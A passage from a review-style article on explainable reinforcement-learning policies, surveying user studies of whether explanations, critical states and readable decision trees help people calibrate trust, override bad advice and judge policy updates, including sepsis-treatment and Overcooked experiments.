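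Participants also rated how connected they felt to the AI, on a scale that included trust. Those who gave higher ratings tended to accept more of its bad advice (r = 0.22) and had not learned more. Explanations that drew a contrast with the predicted choice taught people more than one-sided explanations did, but did not receive significantly higher ratings.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, based their explanations on the action the user wanted. Their agent made coffee in a game kitchen, with odd ingredients such as lava so that common sense wouldn't help. It failed each time because somebody had moved, blocked or removed an object. Seventy people watched videos of these failures and had to identify the object and what had happened to it. Some also saw pictures of how the kitchen would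 have had to look for the agent to do the right thing.

To make the pictures, the researchers trained a network to work backwards from an action and its result to the preceding state. People who saw the pictures understood the failures better and reported more satisfaction and trust. The foil was almost certainly the right one, since anyone watching a robot fail to make coffee wants to know why it didn't succeed. But the other group received no explanation, so the result doesn't show that the pictures work better than a complete policy would. The extra trust is also hard to interpret because every video showed the agent failing.

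Language models make it easier to turn part of a policy into an explanation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, distilled an agent's behavior into a decision tree, took the path for a single state and asked a language model to explain the action from that path. In one of their tasks, a robot in a damaged building heads east. It may be exploring or going to clear rubble. If the path tests only for unexplored rooms, the language model can infer that the robot is exploring, a purpose the tree alone doesn't state.

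But an inferred purpose can be wrong. An expert checked GPT-4's explanations of 20 ambiguous moves by robots that prioritized exploring. Given the path, GPT-4 identified the general strategy 90 percent of the time but the specific goal only 35 percent. Without the path, it never got either right. Newer models may guess better, but the path still doesn't contain the goal.

People predicted the agent's actions more accurately with these explanations and found them as helpful as a human expert's. But they had trouble spotting invented facts, so a reader may be unable to tell whether a stated goal is correct or merely plausible.

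In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated causal models of single decisions slightly higher than a graph of the agent's overall behavior for helping them understand (4.63 against 4.50), and considerably higher for giving enough information (4.38 against 3.75). The single-decision models may have scored higher because they showed whether each influence was positive or negative, rather than because they covered only one decision. The overall graph didn't show this, and one participant complained about it.

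### The wrong theory or the wrong foil

These results may mean that the psychology of explanation doesn't transfer to policies. It concerns why a particular event happened, but most of these experiments asked people to predict new events. Someone who has to predict any move an agent might make needs the whole rule, and a short explanation of one move gives only part of it. The maze results fit this reading well. If it is right, the theory could still be true, but researchers have applied it to a task it wasn't meant for.

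The other reading is that the theory applies, but the explanations used the wrong foils. Alice's rule didn't match anyone's expectation, and PolicyExplainer picks its comparison by distance rather than by what the user expects. In the exercise study, people learned more from the predicted foil than from a random one, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The researchers suspect the gap would have been wider if the random foils had been less reasonable, since almost any exercise suits somebody like Natalie in some way.

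One result from the same study counts against this reading. A person's own choice should be the perfect foil, yet people whose explanations used it scored 43 percent, no better than those whose explanations used a guess at it. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, though, because people who agreed with the AI had nothing to contrast and got a one-sided explanation instead. People also felt less competent when the AI responded to a choice they had already made, which may have discouraged them.

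The first reading is currently more convincing for policies small enough to show in full, but there is too little evidence to choose a reading for larger ones.

An experiment could separate the two by comparing people's own foils with somebody else's. The heating system wouldn't work for this, because with only two actions the foil is always the other one. A maze with five possible moves would:

1. Everyone predicts the agent's move in a set of states, without help. Their wrong predictions are their foils.
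2. One group learns why the agent made its actual move rather than the one they predicted. A second group gets the same kind of explanation with another participant's wrong prediction as the foil. A third group sees the complete tree, and a fourth sees only the correct moves.
3. Everyone predicts the agent's moves in new states, with the explanations out of sight.

Everyone commits to a prediction first, so any discouragement from being corrected affects all four groups. If wrong foils are the problem, people who get their own foils should do better than those who get someone else's, and at least as well as those who saw the tree. If the theory doesn't transfer, both contrastive groups should do about equally well, but worse than the group with the tree. People might also learn more from their own foils but still do worse than with the tree, which would mean that the foil matters but doesn't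 make up for the missing rules. Repeating the test with trees of ten and 100 end points would show whether contrastive explanations become more useful when the policy is too large to fit on the screen.

Such an experiment would have to be large. In the exercise study, the predicted and random foils differed by 0.26 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5 percent level, each group would need about

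$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.26^2} \approx 232$$

people. Madumal and colleagues had 30 in each group, and Narayanan and colleagues analyzed answers from 51 people in total.

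## Whether people trust good policies and distrust bad ones

Madumal and colleagues found that causal explanations did not make people trust their *StarCraft* agent significantly more, and added that the agent may not have deserved more trust. The same doubt applies to any experiment that counts a rise in trust as a success, because an explanation that makes people trust a bad policy more does harm.

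### Two operators and one policy

The policy in the earlier example is right in 80 of 100 cases. It chooses between two actions, so overriding a wrong choice always gives the right one.

The first operator follows 95 percent of the policy's choices, right or wrong. This operator therefore follows 76 of the 80 right choices and overrides 1 of the 20 wrong ones, making 77 right decisions. The second operator follows 90 percent of the right choices (72) and overrides half of the wrong ones (10), making 82 right decisions.

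The second operator follows the policy 82 times out of 100 instead of 95, and does better. A researcher who measured only reliance would wrongly rank the first operator higher. An explanation that made the second operator behave like the first would look like a success, but the operator would make five fewer right decisions in every hundred.

In general, if the policy is right in a share $p$ of cases, and the operator follows a share $f$ of its right choices and overrides a share $o$ of its wrong ones, the share of right decisions is

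$$pf + (1-p)\,o$$

The operator beats the policy only if the mistakes they catch outnumber the good choices they reject, which means

$$\frac{o}{1-f} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a policy is right 80 percent of the time, overriding it improves results only when the operator is more than four times as likely to override a wrong choice as a right one. The second operator barely meets this threshold, overriding 50 percent of wrong choices and 10 percent of right ones. If a policy is right 95 percent of the time, the operator would have to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong choice, so most people would do better to leave a very good policy alone.

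If the policy gets only 40 cases right, the first operator makes 41 right decisions. Someone as good as the second operator at telling right choices from wrong ones would make 66.

### Why a study needs a bad model as well as a good one

Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that most experiments on explanation and trust can't show whether people trust good models and distrust bad ones. Researchers typically explain a model, ask participants to rate their trust in it, and count a higher rating as a success. But they usually don't know how much trust the model deserves, and a good explanation of a poor model should lower trust.

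The invented ratings below, on a five-point scale, illustrate the problem. People rate both policies 3.5 before they see a decision tree.

| Policy | Rating with the tree, if the tree helps people judge the policy | Rating with the tree, if people simply like getting a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Bad | 2.5 | 4.0 |

A researcher who tests only the good policy will see trust rise from 3.5 to 4.0 but won't be able to tell which column is true. Several of the experiments described so far have this limitation. Tambwekar and Gombolay used one driving policy throughout, and Singh and colleagues showed people only a coffee-making agent that failed.

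Miller sets out four requirements for a study of how an explanation affects trust:

1. Participants do a task with a measurable result.
2. They have something to lose by trusting too much or too little, and know it.
3. They can choose whether to rely on the machine.
4. The researchers vary how trustworthy the machine is.

The third requirement applies only to studies of what people do, but Miller thinks researchers need the fourth even if all they want is ratings. Small bonuses or points in a game can satisfy the second. In one of Miller's experiments, some participants created a leaderboard, and people began asking to repeat the experiment without pay to climb it. But experiments with such low stakes are still weak evidence of whether people would trust a system with something serious.

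Researchers can vary an agent's trustworthiness in several ways. In a design Huber and colleagues used in 2021, each participant gets to know two agents, one better than the other, and then chooses which should do each new task without first seeing their answers. A good explanation should lead people to pick the better agent more often. In another design, each participant gets one agent, good or bad, and chooses whether to let it do the task or do it themselves. Researchers can make the bad agent by adding random errors to a good one.

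A single model can also be enough if the researchers know which of its answers are wrong. The apartment-price experiments did this with an apartment that the model badly overpriced. Quality must therefore vary, either between models or between cases.

For experiments of this last kind, Miller describes a trust score by Schmidt and Biessmann. It compares how much a person's answers reveal about the agent's answers with how much they reveal about the correct ones:

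$$T = \frac{I(Y_h, Y_a)}{I(Y_h, Y)}, \qquad I(Y_h, Y_a) = \sum_{y_h,\,y_a} p(y_h,y_a)\,\log\frac{p(y_h,y_a)}{p(y_h)\,p(y_a)}$$

$Y_h$ stands for the person's answers, $Y_a$ for the agent's and $Y$ for the correct ones. The original version divides both the numerator and the denominator by the time taken, which cancels out. A score above 1 is supposed to mean too much trust, a score below 1 too little, and exactly 1 perfect calibration.

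The score works well for the two operators. If each action is right equally often and the errors are spread evenly, the first operator scores about 3.2 and the second exactly 1. But an operator who followed every right choice and overrode every wrong one would score 0.28, which counts as far too much distrust. One who followed only 60 percent of the right choices and half of the wrong ones would score a perfect 1 while making just 58 right decisions. It is safer to report separately how often people follow right choices and how often they follow wrong ones.

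### Showing people the states that matter

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compared a better neural network policy with a worse one, without trying to make either readable. They showed people what each policy did in a few "critical states", where the choice of action matters a great deal. A car on an empty highway can drift a little left or right without harm, but a car in traffic has to slow down at once if the one in front brakes hard.

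The paper gives two definitions. The first uses the policy's own randomness:

$$C_\pi = \{\, s \mid \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) < t \,\}$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy's choice in state $s$. It is high when the policy picks almost at random and close to zero when it nearly always picks the same action. A state counts as critical if the entropy is below a threshold $t$. This test works only if training has rewarded the policy for acting randomly wherever that does little harm, because an ordinary policy may take the same action every time even when the choice makes no difference.

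The second definition uses the rewards the policy expects:

$$C_\pi = \Big\{\, s \;\Big|\; \max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t \,\Big\}$$

A state is critical if the best action is much better than the average action. Huang and colleagues found this definition more reliable. The weight in Q-DAgger is similar, but it compares the teacher's expected reward with that of the worst action.

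In the heating example, failing to preheat before the family returns is 0.7 worse overall than preheating. There are two actions, so the better one is 0.35 above their average. Heating the house when nobody is coming is 0.2 worse than leaving the heating off, so the better action is 0.1 above the average. With a threshold of 0.2, only the hour before the family returns is critical.

Somebody who has seen a policy's critical states can use them to decide when to take over:

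- If the person doesn't think the current state is critical, they leave the policy alone.
- If both the person and the policy treat it as critical, and the person approved of what the policy did in similar states, they also leave it alone.
- If the person thinks it is critical and the policy doesn't, they take over.

A hard frost in an empty house belongs in the last group. The policy's estimated loss from heating the house is only 0.2, the same as on any other day when the house is empty, so frost won't appear among its critical states. To catch this, the householder has to notice that frost is missing from the examples, which is harder than spotting a mistake in one of them.

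An experiment with the game Pong suggests that people notice a wrong action more readily than a missing critical state. Seventy-two participants, in six groups, either saw a set of critical states or read only that the policy won 95 percent of its games. The researchers deliberately put a fault in some of the sets. When the paddle did the wrong thing in one of the states, people trusted the policy much less than when every state was correct (p < 0.0001). When a critical state was missing, their ratings did not fall significantly. Almost half of those who had seen only correct behavior still said they would take control in a critical state like one the policy had just handled well.

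### A better driver and a worse one

For the main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained two networks to steer a car past slower traffic. The better one trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once every 700 time steps. The worse one trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed about once every 640. The difference in crash rates is small, but the worse policy failed in a few simple situations that the better one had learned to handle.

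To choose ten critical states for each policy, a program ran the policy for 10,000 steps, kept the most critical tenth of the states, sorted these into ten groups of similar states and took the most critical state from each group. Sixty people then saw both policies. A third saw the critical states, a third saw a minute of ordinary driving, and a third saw what the policies did in random states.

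People who saw the critical states tended to give the better policy higher trust ratings, but the difference was not significant. The researchers also asked participants how likely they would be to take control in seven critical situations. People who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups did not show this difference. People who had seen the critical states were also less inclined to take over from either policy, so their trust was higher overall as well as better matched to the policies' quality.

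The main result would not have appeared in the trust ratings alone. But participants never took the wheel and only answered a five-point question about what they would do, so the result doesn't necessarily show that behavior is more revealing than opinion. The researchers also combined seven answers per policy for the question about taking control but had only one answer for each trust rating, and more answers make a real difference easier to detect. The main test pooled all seven situations, so it shows that people were warier of the worse policy in general, but not that they knew where it would fail.

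This result complicates the argument for readable policies, because people got better at telling a good policy from a bad one without reading either. They only had to look at ten well-chosen examples and know enough about driving to judge them.

### Noticing that an update has made things worse

People also have to judge whether a new version of a policy is better than the old one. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this with an agent that collected colored balls on a grid while avoiding lava. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step.

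In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent play on one board and corrected any move they disagreed with. A program then picked, from a bank of trained policies, the one that agreed best with the corrections so far. The researchers told participants that the new policy might be better or worse. Some participants then saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected, others on a random board, and others on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. Each of these participants chose which policy to keep. A control group saw no comparison and got every update automatically.

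The researchers analyzed results from 280 people and counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy scored higher on average across 18 boards. When the update had made the agent worse, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7 percent of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected chose correctly 42.0 percent of the time (p = 0.0002), below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

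The familiar board probably misled people because the program had picked the new policy to fit their corrections on that board. In the control group, 74 percent of updates improved the agent's play on that board, but only 65 percent improved it across all the boards. A householder who complains about a cold Tuesday could be misled in the same way if they are shown what the new heating policy does on that Tuesday. They would see a warm house, but not that the policy now heats an empty house every weekend.

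Participants didn't notice which comparison was more useful. They rated their satisfaction at 4.98 out of 7 for the familiar board and 4.90 for the board with the largest difference. They also said that the familiar board better showed them how their feedback had changed the agent, which was true but didn't help them choose.

At the end, participants chose whether to play a round for a bonus themselves or let the agent play it. Among people who had seen the largest differences, those who handed over to the agent had ended up with better agents than those who didn't (p = 0.006), which is what calibrated trust should look like. The other groups showed no such pattern. However, participants in every group rated the agent's skill below their own on average, and the researchers did not report whether handing over earned people more than playing would have, so the higher rate of delegation in this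 group is not clearly a good thing.

The method may be difficult to use outside a laboratory. To find the board where the policies' scores differ most, a program needs the value the user places on every ball and every step. With those values, it could calculate both policies' average scores and report which policy is better. Side-by-side demonstrations would be most useful where nobody has written down what the user wants, but there the program would need another way to choose which differences to show.

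### Seven kinds of explanation and none

Neither of these studies included a readable policy. Andrew Silva, whose team had asked people to trace cart-pole policies by hand in 2020, later compared a decision tree with other kinds of explanation. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Silva, Schrum and colleagues asked 286 people to answer common-sense questions about imaginary people while a virtual agent suggested answers. The agent was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, and when the agent was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong answer.

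Participants rated their trust in the agent on a standard questionnaire. They also filled in a new 30-item survey, scored from 30 to 210, about how well they understood the agent and its explanations.

| Explanation | Average trust | Average rating of explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past cases | 66.2 | 172 |
| What would have changed the answer | 64.7 | 177 |
| A sentence naming the main factor | 63.5 | 170 |
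| None | 63.1 | 158 |
| Importance of each factor | 61.8 | 167 |
| Probability of each answer | 61.3 | 145 |
| Decision tree with three tests | 61.0 | 164 |
| Share of experts who chose each answer | 60.5 | 166 |

No explanation produced significantly more trust than any other, or than no explanation. People who saw the decision tree reported slightly less trust than people who saw no explanation. With about 36 people in each group, the tree's true effect on trust could plausibly be anywhere from a 7-point fall to a 3-point rise. The type of explanation also had no significant effect on how often people accepted the agent's right or wrong suggestions, or on how many questions they answered correctly.

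Yet people who rated the agent as more explainable also reported more trust in it ($\rho$ = 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank). Silva and colleagues conclude from this that an explainable agent is "inherently more trustworthy". The comparison between groups does not support that conclusion, and it is much better evidence because the researchers assigned the explanations at random. The correlation may arise because some people give high ratings to everything. Even the group that received no explanations rated the agent's explainability at 158, well above the survey's midpoint of 120, although the survey asked about explanations they had never received.

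The study may have given trust little chance to develop. Participants were told that each question involved a different agent, and they saw the correct answer after each one. They could also use their own common sense to judge the suggestions, which is often impossible with a policy that runs a turbine.

*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* reports a more favorable result. Its participants managed missions for uninhabited vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. When the system was more transparent, they used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported more trust. When their trust was inappropriate, some participants also got a warning to take their time and check the display carefully. The warning did not make them more accurate, so transparency apparently helped them more than advice to be careful.

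### How closely trust ratings match behavior

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combined 164 comparisons from 30 studies and found an average effect on trust of 0.48 standard deviations. In the table above, where standard deviations were around 10 points, that would be about 5 points. The average is a useful benchmark for the effects of explanations, but it doesn't estimate them, because it covers all kinds of influences on trust, including features of the person and the machine.

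Reviews that look at explanations separately find mixed effects. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers 20 papers on explainability, with an average of 285 participants. Several found that explanations raised trust and reliance, especially when heatmaps helped people with difficult visual tasks. Others found that explanations slowed people down, required more mental effort or did not raise trust. A review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarized in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, likewise found that clear and relevant explanations can raise clinicians' trust, while confusing ones can lower it.

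Averaging such studies is risky because they measure different things. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 24 studies that tested whether people understood the model's behavior, 23 that measured how well people did the task, and only two that measured reliance. The review defines trust as "perceived confidence in a system's competence", which makes it an opinion the user holds.

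Trust ratings predict behavior poorly. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's use of the automation as it became more reliable. An explanation that clearly raises trust ratings may therefore change what people do much less.

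*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, from 2026, estimates the whole chain from explanation to reliance. In its statistical model, explainability is linked to trust through understanding, with a strength of 0.135. Trust is linked to reliance through calibration, with a strength of 0.378. Multiplying the two gives

$$0.135 \times 0.378 \approx 0.051$$

so a rise of one standard deviation in explainability goes with a rise of about a twentieth of a standard deviation in reliance along this route. Even weak links can be real, and this one was statistically significant. But the researchers collected all their data at one time, so the figures can't show that explanations cause understanding, or that understanding causes trust.

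More reliance can also come with more mistakes. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who reported more trust were more likely to switch to the AI's advice when the advice was right, but less likely to keep their own answer when the advice was wrong, and the two effects canceled out.

### The case for stated trust

Researchers still have reason to ask people about trust. Lee and See argue that trust shapes whether people rely on automation, and Miller points out that it also affects whether they adopt a system. An explanation that made people rely on a machine they felt they couldn't trust would be undesirable, because they might stop using the machine as soon as they were free to.

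Evidence from medicine supports this view. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that clinicians' attitudes toward AI, including trust, consistently predicted whether they accepted its recommendations. Their trust was roughly calibrated, since experienced clinicians, who need less help, trusted the AI less than junior ones did. But individual clinicians often couldn't tell good recommendations from bad. The review also found that explanations often raised trust in very effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, which is the pattern Miller wants researchers to look for. Some explanations, however, led people to accept bad advice.

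Suppose a third operator distrusts the policy, ignores it completely and gets 60 cases out of 100 right alone. Following almost all of the policy's advice, as the first operator does, would add 17 right decisions. Becoming as selective as the second would add only five more. When a policy is much better than the people who might use it, getting them to use it matters more than teaching them to judge when to follow it.

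If the policy is right in only 40 cases, though, the same persuasion would lead the third operator to make 19 fewer right decisions. Someone has to find out how often the policy is right before trying to raise anyone's trust in it, and users' trust ratings can't show that.

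## Whether operators and experts decide better with a readable policy

A readable policy could be worth having even if it doesn't increase trust, as long as the people who read it make better decisions. Researchers have tested this with people who work alongside an automated agent, doctors who take advice from one, and people who learn from the policy but make the decisions themselves.

### Building a house with a robot

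In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had people build a house in the video game Minecraft with help from a robot. The robot could collect materials and craft some of the parts, but only the person could build. Two decision trees, each with only four end points, controlled the robot. One estimated what the person was doing, and the other used that estimate to choose the robot's next action. The researchers wrote the trees by hand and adjusted them using a trial with 30 people to make the robot a helpful partner.

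The first experiment tested whether people could understand the robot. Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of play with each of three displays: no explanation, a status line with the trees' current outputs, and the trees themselves with the active path highlighted. Every two minutes the researchers interrupted them with questions. The status line and the trees both helped people understand how the robot made decisions, but only the trees made them significantly better at predicting what it would do next or in a different situation (p < 0.05).

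The second experiment measured how long people took to finish the house. Thirty people, all with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft, built it once alone and then three times with the robot, once with each display. The researchers told them they were working with three different robots, although the program never changed. The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the other 13 novices.

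Novices finished sooner with the status line than with the trees or no explanation (p < 0.05 for both). The trees didn't speed them up compared with no explanation. Experts took longer with an explanation than without one (p < 0.05). They also took longer when the display covered both of the robot's trees than when it covered only the one that chose its actions.

The display that best helped people predict the robot therefore didn't help anyone build faster. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts lost more by paying attention to the explanations than they gained from understanding the robot. This is plausible, because the game doesn't stop while a player reads. With a status line, a player can see in a second that the robot is fetching stone and go to fetch something else. The robot was also designed to cooperate, so there were few mistakes to catch. But the groups were small, and the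 researchers divided participants into novices and experts after seeing the data, so the difference between the two groups needs to be replicated.

Players still rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its trees than when they had no explanation. Paleja and colleagues write that all users also found it more trustworthy, but the significant difference in trust came from the 15 people whose displays showed only one of the two trees.

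### Editing a teammate's policy

A later experiment moved the reading to the breaks between rounds and let some people change the policy they read. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a person and an automated cook made soups in the game Overcooked and shared a score. In one kitchen, a barrier separated the cooks, so they had to pass each other ingredients. The other kitchen was open and they could work separately, but soups that mixed onions and tomatoes earned more and were easier to cook if they passed ingredients across the counter.

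Fifty people, ten in each group, played four rounds in each kitchen.

| Group | Teammate's policy | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Decision tree | The person saw the tree and could change it |
| Retraining | Decision tree | A program adapted the tree to the person's play for five minutes, then displayed it |
| Viewing | Decision tree | The person saw the tree |
| Hidden tree | The same tree | The person saw nothing |
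| Network | Neural network | The person saw nothing |

The viewing and hidden-tree groups had the same teammate, so comparing them shows what reading the policy adds. It had no measurable effect on scores, but with ten people in each group, only a large effect would have been detectable. The pruned trees were also small, with two end points for one kitchen and three for the other, so a person might have learned most of the policy from a single round of play.

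In the open kitchen, people who could edit the tree scored higher than people who could only look at it (p < 0.05), and they improved over the four rounds (p < 0.01). In the divided kitchen, editing gave no significant advantage, though several editors beat the best score in the network group. Average scores in that kitchen fell after the first round and recovered in the last. People who already knew about decision trees improved more in the open kitchen. Usability scores for the editing tool averaged 58, but ranged from below 35 to above 75.

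Since looking at the tree didn't help, the editors probably did better mainly because their changes improved their teammate, and less because they understood it. The original tree had plenty of room for improvement, averaging 171 points in simulations of the open kitchen, compared with 295 for the network. Still, people can hardly edit a policy they can't read, so they needed a readable policy to make these improvements.

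The network was the best teammate overall. It beat all four tree groups in the divided kitchen and all but the editors in the open one. This comparison mixes readability with skill, because the network was the stronger player from the start, but it reflects the choice a designer would have faced with these training methods. In the open kitchen, neither kind of teammate came close to the 408 scored by two simple hand-written programs that shared ingredients.

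The results for trust count against the argument that people trust a policy because they can read it. In the open kitchen, people reported more trust in the network than in the retrained tree, even though they could read only the tree. Paleja and colleagues observe that people generally rated higher-scoring agents better.

### Repairing a policy by hand

A small edit can improve a policy a lot when the editor knows what is wrong with it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes INTERPRETER, a method that copies a neural network into a short Python program of if-else tests. Some of these tests compare two readings, such as the heights of the paddle and the ball in Pong.

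The manual for the submarine game *Seaquest* tells players to rescue divers, but the game awards points for killing enemies, not for each diver picked up. The network had therefore learned not to surface with the divers it collected, and the program copied this behavior. The researchers added one line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up whenever it is carrying a diver. The share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent.

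The Pong program had a fault that would be harder to notice by watching it play than by reading it. One of its six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the height of the ball. The two were almost perfectly correlated during training, so this did no harm until the researchers tried a version of the game in which the opponent stands still after hitting the ball. They replaced the opponent's height with the ball's, which fixed the problem without retraining or hurting performance in the normal game.

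A householder could repair the heating tree in the same way, by adding a first test that turns the heating on whenever the room is below 5 degrees. This would protect the pipes while the family is away.

However, the researchers made these edits themselves, and earlier work had already identified both faults. The edits show that a readable policy is easy to repair, but not that an operator would find the fault or choose a good repair. The *Seaquest* figure also counts only whether the submarine saved at least one diver, so the new line might still be a poor way to save many. Nineteen machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's program for Pong above three other kinds of policy for interpretability and trust, which here meant being able to check that the agent acts for the right reasons, but they did not have to repair anything.

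### Advice on treating sepsis

Doctors who receive a recommendation can refuse it, unlike a cook with an automated partner. Several teams have studied how doctors respond to recommendations for treating sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient.

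Komorowski and colleagues trained the AI Clinician, a policy for choosing these doses, on hospital records. It assigns a patient to one of 750 states and looks up the best of 25 combinations of the two treatments. Anyone can follow the lookup, but the assignment is harder to follow because a program forms the states by grouping patients with similar vital signs and laboratory results. The explanations in the following studies describe which measurements mattered or what the alternatives were, but they don't make it possible for a doctor to follow the whole policy by hand.

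Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the AI Clinician and asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to treat four patients from past records while thinking aloud. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to raise, lower or maintain the fluids and the vasopressors. They treated the first patient without help, the second with the AI's advice alone, the third with advice and a chart of the most important measurements, and the fourth with advice and a chart of alternative treatments. The researchers chose moments when the AI's advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

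Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of measurements than when it came as plain text (p = 0.018). They also said the chart version made them more confident in their own choice than the text did. But they chose the AI's treatment about 42 percent of the time with each of the three displays, compared with 33 percent when they had not seen the advice. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so practice may have affected the ratings.

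Explanations could also make a case feel harder. Clinicians rated cases as about one point more challenging with the chart of alternatives than with no AI. One physician had assumed that the advice depended on central venous pressure, but the chart listed a kidney measurement instead, and the physician spent extra effort guessing where the advice came from.

The recordings show that counting accepted and rejected advice misses much of how clinicians responded to it. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, three either took or rejected its advice as a whole, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The other twelve negotiated, as Sivaraman and colleagues call it. They might accept the fluids but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or give fluids now and wait a couple of hours before deciding on the rest. Of the four groups, this one rated the advice most useful.

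Negotiation complicates any claim about the policy's benefits because the AI Clinician estimates a treatment's value on the assumption that doctors will keep following the policy afterwards. A clinician who accepts part of one recommendation and ignores the next is following a different policy, which nobody has evaluated.

They may have good reasons to do so. Eleven of the 24 said they would want more information from the bedside, for example from raising the patient's legs to see how the blood pressure responds. The AI had no access to such tests, and explaining how the policy uses its data can't make up for the data it lacks. It also recommended some doses that clinicians found absurdly small. One clinician compared 75 milliliters of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

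### Whether explanations change prescriptions

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured doses instead of yes-or-no agreement. Eighty-six intensive-care doctors each used a computer to prescribe for 16 patients. For each patient, they saw either no advice, other doctors' prescriptions, the AI's suggested doses, or those doses with a list of the measurements that had contributed most to them.

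The AI's suggestions changed what doctors prescribed. Fluid doses differed from those of unaided doctors by an average of 90 milliliters an hour with the plain suggestion and 85 with the explanation. For vasopressors, the change was the same with and without the explanation. Doctors took about as long over each patient in all four conditions, so they can't have spent much extra time studying the explanations.

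The doctors gave the explanations low marks, averaging 2.22 out of 5 among doctors in training and 1.97 among senior doctors. Those who called the explanations useful followed the explained advice no more closely than those who didn't, so a hospital that surveyed its staff about such a system would learn little about how the explanations affected their prescriptions.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explanations had so little effect. The suggestion alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion, or a list of measurements may explain too little. Some doctors also objected that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. That objection would apply to a readable policy too, because a learned policy is most valuable when it has found a pattern that doctors don't know about, and its reasons will then look implausible to them.

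We can't tell from either study whether explanations improved treatment, because the right doses are unknown. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021) avoids this problem by using antidepressant choices for imaginary patients. Five specialists scored the options for each patient, so the researchers knew which recommendations were good or bad. Nagendran and colleagues report that explanations did not protect clinicians from the deliberately bad recommendations.

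### A simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors in more realistic conditions. In the experiment, 38 intensive-care doctors visited a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each treated six patients, choosing doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had invented the recommendations, and two of the six were dangerous, extreme overdoses or underdoses. The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, including the most important measurements and how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives.

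Doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones if a machine were about to administer them. Counting requests for a senior opinion raises the first figure to 92 percent. The nurse, following a script, tried to persuade some of the doctors to change their decisions and succeeded 5 percent of the time.

These doctors were about 2.9 times as likely to stop a bad recommendation as a good one. Overriding at that ratio helps on balance only if fewer than about 74 percent of the recommendations are safe, by the threshold worked out earlier for the two operators, and in this experiment 67 percent were. A system good enough for a hospital should be safe far more often than that, and doctors who stopped 29 percent of its good advice might then do more harm than good. But the calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad, and giving a dangerous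 dose is usually much worse than withholding a reasonable one.

The explanations don't seem to have helped the doctors spot the danger. Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of the doctors, who looked at unsafe recommendations 37 percent more often than at safe ones. They didn't look more at the explanations, or go back to the patient's chart and monitor. Most likely they recognized an extreme dose from experience. The experiment had no comparison group without explanations. Adding one would make it a better test of explanations, as would using a mistake that only the reasoning revealed.

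*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, argues for this kind of measurement in general, because trust ratings and final decisions can't show whether a person checked the AI's advice against the original evidence.

### Flowcharts as lessons

A person can also learn a readable policy and follow it without an agent. In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020) tried this with a game in which a monkey climbs a tree. The player chooses one of six three-step paths. Each of the 12 places on the tree hides a gain or a loss, and the player can pay $1 to look at any of them before choosing.

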